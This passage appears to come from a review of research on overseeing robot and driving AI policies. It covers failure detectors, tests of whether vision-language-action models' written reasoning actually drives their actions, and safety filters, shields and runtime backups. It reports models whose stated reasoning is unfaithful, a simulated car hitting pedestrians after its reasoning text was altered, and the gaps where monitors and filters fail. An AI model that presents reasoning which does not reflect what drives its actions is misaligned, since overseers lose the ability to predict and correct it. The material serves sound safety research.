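Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks it hadn't trained on. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 across four simulated tests, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE added less than a millisecond per step. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. No detector scored above 0.64 on the held-out tasks. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

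The delay before an alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Gu and colleagues compared SAFE's alarms in simulation with the moments when a person judged that each failure had begun, and report that SAFE could sometimes raise an alarm before then. The conformal limit on false alarms is not guaranteed to hold for new tasks, and SAFE exceeded it in three of five tests on unseen tasks.

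### Requiring two warning signs

Collecting examples of failures can damage a robot or its surroundings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a detector that learns only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

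FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is with two networks that take in the policy's internal summary of the camera images and the robot's position. One network has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on successful runs. The second network's copy is usually accurate for familiar observations and inaccurate for new ones, so FIPER uses the error as a novelty score.

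For uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy, sorts them into bins and calculates their entropy:

$$E = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of samples in bin $j$. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If four of eight samples go left and four go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If all eight fall into different bins, it is 3 bits. A measure based on the distance between movements could wrongly indicate great uncertainty when there is a clear choice between left and right.

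FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. In three simulated and two real tasks, some with changed objects or starting positions, it caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Its correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. Requiring only one total to exceed its threshold caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

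The 35% false-alarm rate is far above the limits of 1% to 10% that the researchers had set, partly because those limits apply only to successes in familiar conditions, and partly because the thresholds with the best overall results lack the mathematical guarantee. A version with the guarantee flagged 16% of successes, but it caught only 72% of failures and took longer to catch them.

### Altered scenes and hidden moments of failure

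Two detectors from 2026 keep SAFE's approach of learning from both successes and failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) changes the data by adding clutter and other objects to scenes, rewording the instructions, and running the robot again under these conditions. It uses the new runs both to train the detector and to set its thresholds. Changing both the scenes and the instructions worked better than changing either alone.

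*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* changes how the detector learns. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl, but SAFE's training treats the whole run as a failure, including the good grasp. Hide-and-Seek instead compares the highest score in a failed run, $s^f$, with the highest in a successful one, $s^s$:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{s}\right)$$

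The margin $m$ is the gap between the two runs' peak scores that training aims for. With a margin of 1, peaks of 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one give a penalty of 0.7. This penalty depends only on the peaks, so the detector can learn to give the good grasp a low score. A second penalty encourages scores in a failed run to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

On unseen simulated tasks with OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for SAFE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that were flagged and the share of successful runs that were not, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also used a measure that gives less credit for later alarms, on which SAFE scored 0.590. The gap between SAFE's two scores implies that its correct alarms came, on average, at least 37% of the way through a failed run.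 The same calculation gives at least 34% for Hide-and-Seek.

### Results on real robots and in changed conditions

All four detectors have been through tests on real robots, but the tests used different tasks and measures:

| Detector | Real-robot test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Unseen tasks, three at a time | AUROC of at most 0.64 |
| FIPER | Folding a rope and pushing a chair, partly in changed conditions | Balanced accuracy of 0.85 and 0.96 |
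| SAFECAST | New objects, tasks, lighting and clutter, with two VLA models | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Unseen tasks with cubes and in a toy kitchen | Balanced accuracy of 0.91 and 0.97 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE's F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.75 in the same conditions. But with the first model, π0, a program that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. Such a program would be useless, so the comparison mainly shows that F1 is a poor measure when failures are common. The SAFECAST scores are also averages over a wide range of thresholds, including some that an operator would never choose. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the guarantee on false alarms, and that it may not help with changes unlike those in its training data.

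Hide-and-Seek has the strongest evidence on unseen tasks, and SAFE scored 0.80 and 0.88 on the same robot. But failures made up more than a third of those runs. If only 20 runs in 1,000 failed, and the detector caught 91% of failures and flagged 9% of successes, it would raise about 18 correct alarms and 88 false ones.

FIPER's results come from policies trained for a single task, and its two scores seem to work less well on large VLA models. In the Hide-and-Seek experiments, its uncertainty score alone had a balanced accuracy of only about 0.6 on unseen tasks. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested versions of both scores separately on π0.5. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the robot succeeded only 21% of the time, yet both scores did no better than guessing. Their own method, which makes small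 random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the resulting actions disagree, reached 0.613 on that set and 0.902 on another set with moved objects.

Lee and Har note that vision-language-action (VLA) models can be overconfident when they fail, repeating memorised movements and ignoring the instruction. An uncertainty score would miss a robot that confidently reached for the place where an object used to be.

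### Task failure is not the same as harm

In these studies, "failure" means that the robot didn't complete its task. Gu and colleagues label a run 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, regardless of any damage or injury. If someone told a robot to put a metal fork in a blender and it did, the run would count as a success. Training on that run would teach SAFE to give similar runs low failure scores. SAFE would probably flag a robot that froze instead of obeying, although freezing would be safer.

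Some runs in the steering experiments counted as successes despite bad outcomes. Without steering, Buurmeijer's robot held the coffee mug by its rim in 86% of runs, with part of its gripper in the coffee, and all of these runs counted as successful grasps. When π0.5 did what Grant and colleagues had told it not to do, the simulator recorded the task as complete.

Detecting harm requires different labels. If one of Buurmeijer's observers predicts that the robot will choose the fork, it could trigger an alarm as well as a correction. But somebody must first recognise that a fork is dangerous in a blender and harmless on a plate, then collect labelled examples. For injuries to people, most of those examples would have to come from simulation or staged tests, and a detector trained on them might not work as well on a real robot.

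## Whether an agent's stated reasoning explains its actions

Some VLA models write a few sentences before they move. If those sentences gave the real reasons for the movement, an overseer could check them and perhaps stop a dangerous action before it began. In several models the sentences don't give the real reasons, and finding out which models these are takes experiments.

### Writing before acting

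Developers call this practice embodied chain of thought. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy trained to write text in three parts. The policy first describes the scene, such as a fallen tree across its lane. It then gives a reason for a manoeuvre, such as that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. Finally, it names the manoeuvre, with one term for speed, such as "yield", and one for direction, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". After writing this text, it outputs a trajectory, here a series of positions for the car to pass through.

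Other models use different formats for their stated reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models write a single sentence, for example that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A model controlling a robot arm may restate the task, list a plan, pick the next sub-task and describe the movement that sub-task needs.

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Lu, You and colleagues trained three versions of the same policy. The first learned to write reasoning text, and the part of the network that produces actions had access to it. The second learned to write the same reasoning, but the action-producing part never had access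 to the current text. The third was trained without any reasoning text.

On four sets of driving and robot-arm tasks, the version whose actions ignored the current text did as well as the version whose actions used it. Its success rate was also up to 17.1 percentage points higher than that of the version trained without reasoning, although on some tasks it also had the advantage of keeping its earlier text as memory. Learning to write about a scene apparently gave the network a better internal representation of it, which improved its actions. The text an overseer reads can therefore come from useful training and still have no effect on the movement that follows it.

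### Changing the words

The direct test of faithfulness is a causal intervention on the text. In Foutter and colleagues' definition, overwriting the stated manoeuvre of a faithful policy should give

$$p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_3 = z_3'),\, o,\, z_1,\, z_2) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $z_1$ the scene description, $z_2$ the justification, $z_3$ the manoeuvre and $a$ the trajectory. "Do" means a researcher sets the manoeuvre to $z_3'$ instead of letting the policy choose it. If the policy wrote "lane keeping" and the researcher changes this to "turn right", a faithful policy should turn right. If it stays in its lane, the images must have influenced the trajectory without going through the text.

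Taken literally, the formula is too strict because its right-hand side leaves out the observation. A car cannot turn right safely using only the words "turn right". A more practical requirement is that changing the text should change the manoeuvre, while the cameras supply the details.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in a driving simulator. While Alpamayo 1.5 was driving on an empty street, they replaced its reasoning with text about a pedestrian or a car ahead. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by an average of 0.35 metres with the pedestrian text and 0.39 metres with the car text. Text that called for acceleration increased the distance by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the car text, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing,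 so the editing procedure did not cause the effect.

The text also affected another model, ORION, but its meaning didn't seem to matter. Nguyen and colleagues took text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout another run. The inserted text shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, compared with 81.4% for the same words in random order and 90.4% for the single word "depicts", repeated.

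Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models. Any change of wording might disturb a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

The function $D$ is the average distance between two trajectories, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the one that follows the model's own text. If a reversed decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. All the figures below are in metres:

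| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The trajectories of AutoVLA and ORION shifted more when the text was removed than when the decision in it was changed. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse, which fits the simulator results, but the largest shift from altering its text was only 19% of the shift from blanking its cameras. Manalu and colleagues see this as weak coupling, but the comparison is hard to interpret. A car that follows the changed text by nudging left instead of right ends up only slightly off its original path, whereas a car without camera images could go almost anywhere. The measure also records only how far the trajectory moved,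 not whether it moved as the new text required.

The older Alpamayo R1 reacted less consistently in these tests, and its reactions in the simulator were three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to RL training that rewarded version 1.5 for matching its actions to its stated reasoning, though they say version 1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data.

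A model that acts on its stated reasoning will also act on mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in Alpamayo 1.5's path in simulation and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. When the model used its own reasoning, the car stopped every time. The simulated images differ from the real footage that Alpamayo trained on, which probably made the model rely more on the text than it would on a real road.

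### When words and actions agree

Comparing the words with the action is much easier than editing the text. A mismatch indicates that the stated manoeuvre did not produce the trajectory, since the two would match if it had. A match is much weaker evidence that it did, because the camera images could have produced the words and the trajectory separately.

An agent's actions may agree with its stated reasoning without being caused by it. ORION's actions agreed with its stated changes of speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. This was the highest agreement among the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested, yet shuffled words affected ORION as much as coherent ones. AutoVLA went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, but giving it a decision from another scene moved its trajectory only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA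 also receives a driving instruction, which could account for both the words and the turn.

Alpamayo 1.5 went to the side it had named in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance would predict. Some of its sentences concern small nudges, and Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the trajectory ended, so a nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. They found stronger evidence of a mismatch when they erased the object named in a model's stated reason from the camera images and reran the model. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its trajectory stayed about the same.

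Foutter and colleagues check more than the last step. They ask whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Their score multiplies the five answers:

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

Each $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not, so a single failure makes the score 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy would always score 1, but the proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before. Without that assumption, a policy might falsely detect a pedestrian, write about the pedestrian and brake for that reason. Its text would be faithful but would fail the first check, so the score also measures accuracy and coherence. The researchers acknowledge that a policy could also pass every check while computing its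 actions without using the text.

### Training with the Pinocchio critic

Better driving doesn't reliably come with better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two Alpamayo checkpoints, saved before and after RL training, on 200 samples. An annotator used the camera image to judge whether each checkpoint's reasoning text fitted the scene, and also judged whether the two texts differed substantially. The researchers then checked which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the expert driver's.

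RL improved sideways accuracy most reliably when the reasoning also improved. But accuracy also improved when both checkpoints gave similar reasoning that didn't fit the scene, and even when the earlier checkpoint's reasoning was better. The researchers call the link between reasoning and accuracy inconclusive, and 200 samples split into several categories are too few to support a much stronger claim.

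They then built Pinocchio, a critic that judges each of the five links. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled Pinocchio's training examples. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the judgements, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new examples was 0.87. The researchers used its scores and trajectory accuracy as the reward for training a driving policy by reinforcement learning.

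Foutter and colleagues trained the policy on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. Gemini rated 61.4% of its outputs consistent overall, compared with 57.5% for a policy rewarded for reasoning like the expert examples and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate trajectories. They report these differences as improvements of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The policy's average trajectory error was 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the one trained only for accuracy. Since Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels and Gemini also rated the results, some of the improvement may come from the policy learning which outputs Gemini tends to rate as consistent.

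A further test used 66 scenes to which an image generator had added a rare hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its trajectory in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference of five scenes to three could easily be due to chance. The Pinocchio-trained policy's trajectory alone was a proper response in 31.8% of scenes, and its reasoning alone in 18.2%. Even after this training, the policy sometimes reacted to a hazard in a way that an overseer could not have predicted from its reasoning.

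### Choosing the action that fits the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a robot arm's written plans were always correct on one set of familiar tasks, and that most failures came from carrying them out. For example, the plan might be to pick up a can of soup while the arm grasped the cream cheese. When the plan is sound but the movement isn't, a separate program can look for a better movement.

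One method samples several possible action sequences from the policy and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model compares these outcomes with the written plan, and the robot carries out the sequence whose predicted outcome fits best. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined known skills in new ways.

The method also makes the program's choice of action depend on the plan, which may not have been true inside the policy. This works only if at least one of the sampled sequences fits the plan and the predictions are accurate. In simulation, the researchers could predict outcomes with copies of the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which might miss an important detail, just as the blue square disappeared from the imperfect Sokoban models. The check also does not protect against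 a bad plan. If the plan were to put a metal fork in a blender, the program would pick the action that best carried it out.

### Correcting the reasoning first

TRUST, a monitor that Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, checks the reasoning while the policy is still writing it. It estimates

$$V(o, r_{\le t}) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid o,\, r_{\le t})$$

where $r_{\le t}$ is the text so far and $Y$ is 1 if the finished reasoning will be correct. "Correct" means that it fits the scene and proposes appropriate behaviour. If a driving model begins a sentence about a stopped vehicle and there is no such vehicle, the estimate should drop. Once it falls below a threshold, TRUST flags the text and can steer what comes next. It scores the ten likeliest next tokens and raises the probability of those that should lead to correct reasoning. It needs only the images and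 the text, so it works without access to the policy's internal activity.

On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST caught 86.4% of the texts that an AI judge considered wrong and flagged 10.3% of those it considered right. Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 simulated drives that the model normally handled badly, steering reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. Steering also increased the model's response time by about 81%.

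The same method did not improve the performance of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy. Steering raised the accuracy of its claims about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 runs, the policy succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. When its reasoning text included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way during the next ten steps in only 9% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 15% and barely moved in the rest, though some of those delays may have been harmless because the arm had not yet reached the object.

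An earlier study, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026), found that DeepThinkVLA does use the object names in its reasoning text. Across 40 simulated tasks, putting wrong object names in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. Reversing spatial terms, such as "left" for "right", and shuffling the sentences each changed it by less than four points. Wrong names had the largest effect, a drop of 19.3 points, in a group of tasks that all share one scene, where the image alone doesn't show what the robot should do.

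Karnik and colleagues also altered object names and found no drop. The two studies used different tasks and different edits, and Trinh and colleagues had far more data, with 2,400 runs for each kind of corruption. If Trinh and colleagues' result holds, an overseer of this policy should pay attention to which object the text names but give little weight to the directions or step order it gives.

### Reasoning without words

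Writing out reasoning takes time that a moving robot may not have. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast ECoT*, 2025) measured about five seconds per step for an early embodied chain-of-thought model. They cut this to 0.7 seconds by reusing the parts of the text that rarely change and generating the rest in parallel. The text remains readable, but in the fastest version the robot acts without waiting for the latest update, so the text may describe an earlier moment.

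Many developers are replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which the model passes vectors (lists of numbers) from one stage of its computation to the next. In *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), Bai, Lyu and colleagues first train a model to write out its reasoning, then replace the words with vectors, a few at a time, until no text remains. Finally, they train the part that turns the result of this reasoning into movements. This cut response time by up to 90% compared with written reasoning. A survey of driving models, *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists speed-ups of five to ten times for such methods. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reports better driving as well as faster responses.

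*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) gives a reason for the change besides speed. One written step, such as "complete subtask 1", covers many separate movements and gives little guidance about the next one. The paper's policy never turns its vectors into text. On two real robots, it completed 40.4% and 26.3% more sub-tasks than π0.5.

The overseer no longer has the text that TRUST would check or the plan that a program could compare with the predicted outcomes. Researchers can still alter the vectors and watch what the robot does, but to change "lane keeping" to "turn right" they must first find out which numbers represent the manoeuvre. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), probes recovered the geometry of the scene and the robot's progress from the vectors, but like other monitors of internal activity, they detect only what they have been trained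 to detect. The vectors may also contain very little, since the survey reports that they can degenerate into trivial representations if training doesn't supervise them directly.

Losing an agent's stated reasoning matters more to an overseer if that reasoning was faithful. DeepThinkVLA did just as well without its text, so an overseer would lose little more than a misleading commentary if it were removed. Removing Alpamayo 1.5's text would take away a means of correction that reduced collisions.

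Lu and colleagues' policy can skip writing text on tasks that don't need memory, which makes it up to 3.4 times faster than the version that reads its reasoning before acting. An operator could still have it write the text for display, but that text could not have caused the current movement. On tasks that do need memory, such as pressing a button a set number of times, the policy writes each entry in a text record while the robot is moving and reads it before later actions. An overseer who spotted a miscount in the record could correct it before the robot acted on it.

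## Filters, backup controllers and human takeover

A safety filter checks each command an agent sends to a system before the command takes effect. It needs information about the system's current state, what the command would do and which outcomes are unacceptable, but not about why the agent chose the command. It therefore works the same way whether the agent is competent, confused or pursuing the wrong goal. REGUARD's corrective rules for network controllers also change actions without explaining them, though they are meant to improve performance rather than guarantee safety.

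### How a shield decides

A shield is a filter that enforces a formal safety rule. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a program that builds shields for agents trained in Gymnasium environments. The user supplies a rule, such as "never enter the lava", a maximum risk, and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Before training starts, the program calculates the risk of every action $a$ in every state $s$:

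$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the probability that the agent eventually breaks the rule if it acts as safely as possible from the next state $s'$. Suppose a step along an icy ledge has a 10% chance of sliding the agent into lava. Otherwise, it puts the agent on a tile from which even the safest route has a 2% chance of ending in lava. The step's risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. If the user set the maximum at 0.05, the shield would block the step.

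While the agent runs, the shield checks each proposed action against the set permitted in the current state. It lets permitted actions through unchanged and replaces any other action with a permitted one. The user chooses the replacement rule, which could select a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the agent values most. Another version gives the agent the permitted set in advance, so that it never proposes anything else. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a set. Replacing actions afterwards works with any algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns about the effects of its choices.

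Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, with the maximum risk set at 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and they designed the shield on the assumption that the opponent would make the worst possible moves. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal without getting caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

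The main drawback is the need for a model. TempestPy generates one automatically for its own grid worlds, but for other environments the user has to write it in a specialised language and translate the agent's observations into the model's states. The program also lists every state separately, which restricts it to small problems. LunarLander, for example, has six continuous readings and two leg sensors. Dividing each continuous reading into just 20 ranges would give 256 million states, and the model would need probabilities for four actions in each one.

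### Limiting the total risk

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a row, each with a 5% chance of an accident, although it could avoid all further risk after any of them. A shield with a 5% maximum would permit all ten, because it judges each action as if the agent will behave safely afterwards. The chance of at least one accident would be about 40%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that an older and widely used kind of probabilistic shield has the same weakness. It blocks only actions that are much riskier than the safest alternative, so small risks can add up.

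Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with some agents that respect the limit. In the example used for the proof, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and one that always ends in disaster. The permitted risk is 50%. An agent that would take the disastrous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, whichever room that is, but an agent that would take it in either room always ends in disaster. When an agent is about to take the disastrous action in one room, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the other. A shield that permits the action in both rooms fails to enforce the limit, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

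This problem disappears if the permitted risk is zero, because the shield can then check each action separately. But a zero limit blocks every action that has any chance of leading to disaster, which may be most actions.

A shield therefore has to assume what the agent would have done in situations that didn't occur. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour, and their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous. In one of their examples, the chance of disaster is limited to 20%. The safest possible agent has a 10% chance and the most dangerous has a 27.1% chance. The optimistic shield lets the agent add up to 10 percentage points of risk to the safest agent's 10%, so it allows a first choice that adds 4.5 points. The pessimistic shield requires the agent to act at least 7.1 points more safely than the most dangerous agent before it permits any risky choice.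 It blocks the same first choice, which is only 4.05 points safer.

In experiments, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. The pessimistic shield does, but it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. As a compromise, Heck and colleagues build a shield from records of what the agent tries to do. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds recorded choices one at a time, after checking that even the most dangerous agent it would now permit stays within the limit. These shields kept their guarantee and interfered much less, though they can need very large records. They can also permit new choices only after a run ends, because updating during a run can let an unsafe policy through.

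All these shields need correct probabilities, which are seldom available outside a simulator. If an agent crosses a tile 100 times without slipping, the best single estimate of the chance of a slip is zero, but at 95% confidence the true chance could be as high as 3%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and have the shield assume the worst value in the range. The shield starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted probability of breaking the rule. At each step, the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state so that, even in the worst case, the average doesn't exceed the current budget. This keeps the total risk within the limit with a chosen level of confidence. With little data, the ranges are wide and the shield is very restrictive. With more data, the agents in the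 experiments recovered most of the lost reward. Shields that relied on single best estimates could exceed the limit.

### A speed limit near a wall

Motor commands are continuous, so a filter can't keep a list of permitted ones. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter sends the command closest to the agent's request that satisfies

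$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge, and this speed limit falls as the system gets closer. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that finding the closest permitted command is usually a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Take a cart approaching a wall. Let $h$ be its distance $d$ from the wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. Distance falls at the cart's speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le 0.5d$, and the filter sends whichever is lower, the agent's request or this limit:

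| Distance from the wall | Agent's request | Limit | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.4 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 3 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

If the agent always asks for 3 m/s, the cart takes 4.6 seconds to go from 2 metres to 0.2 metres from the wall. It keeps slowing down after that and, in theory, never touches it.

This depends on several assumptions. The distance sensor must be accurate. If it reads 10 centimetres too high, the filter still permits 0.05 m/s when the cart reaches the wall. The brakes must be good enough to follow the limit, which at 2 metres means slowing by 0.5 m/s every second. The cart must also start within the limit. If it is already travelling at 3 m/s and its brakes can take off only 1 m/s every second, it needs 4.5 metres to stop and will hit the wall whatever the filter commands. Finally, the filter must react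 quickly. If it updated its command only every two seconds, the cart would cover the whole 2 metres at 1 m/s before the next update. (The wall must also stay where it is, which is not a safe assumption about a person.)

Engineers can allow for known errors with a margin. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under certain conditions, a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe region. For example, if a sloping floor made the cart approach 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, the enlarged region would extend 10 centimetres past the wall, so the engineer would have to set the boundary at least that far in front of the wall.

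### When the filter confuses the agent

Filters can stop an agent from finishing its task. A robot heading straight for a goal behind an obstacle may stop permanently, because the agent keeps sending the forward command and the filter keeps cancelling it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* studies these unintended stopping points, along with cases where the filtered system circles endlessly or keeps moving farther away without limit.

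A filter that pushes a robot aside to avoid a moving object can also leave a learned policy in positions that its training data never covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured the effect on three simulated robot-arm tasks with an object moving across the table. The arm succeeded in 91% of runs with a standard controller and no protection, but in 4% with a control barrier function.

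Their alternative, PACS, keeps the arm on the path that the policy planned and only slows or stops it. At each check, it calculates everywhere the object could reach and everywhere the arm could be before it stopped. If the two areas overlap, it brakes. A stricter version requires the arm to be stationary whenever contact is possible, while a looser one allows contact too gentle to injure anyone. Success rates were 69% with the stricter version, 72% with the looser one and 70% with the safety check switched off, so most of the drop from 91% came from other parts of the method rather than from the braking. The guarantee requires known limits on the object's speed and acceleration, on sensor error and delay, and on how far the arm can stray from its planned path.

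### A trusted backup

Runtime assurance allows an untrusted controller to run as long as a trusted backup could still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the simplest form, which has a monitor and a switch:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{backup}} & \text{if waiting longer would leave the backup too little room} \\ u_{\text{agent}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

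The monitor can make this decision by simulating the backup's manoeuvre from the current state. It has to detect unsafe states even when they break no rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no backup can stop it in time. If the cart's brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second, full braking can stop it within 2 metres from any speed up to 2 m/s. At that distance, the monitor would have to switch to the backup before the cart exceeded 2 m/s.

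A backup also needs somewhere safe to take the system. A car can stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its backup might circle at a safe height. The designer must also decide when the backup should return control to the main controller. Returning it too early can make the system switch rapidly between the two, which wears out equipment.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters is one example, in which the untrusted controller is usually a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could check thoroughly in advance and pilots already knew from their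 training.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find the right moment to intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers decided from these tests that a recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, after an alert pilot would already have acted. A lift door can be set to reopen more readily, because reopening unnecessarily does very little harm.

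The big advantage for an overseer is that the backup gets no harder to prove safe as the agent becomes more complex. The proof also still holds after the agent is retrained, while a proof about the policy itself may not. Hobbs and colleagues still say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

### Four ways a filter can fail

A filter enforces only the rules it is given. A robot could put a metal fork in a blender without breaking any limit on speed or force. Rules can also be too broad. A system that pulled up from every descent would make landing impossible, so Auto GCAS needs an exception for landings. Each exception leaves a situation in which the filter offers no protection.

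The filter's model of the world may also be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses it, and the robot may be unable to stop by the time the obstacle reappears. A mathematical guarantee based on that model would not protect the real robot, even though it would still be valid for the model.

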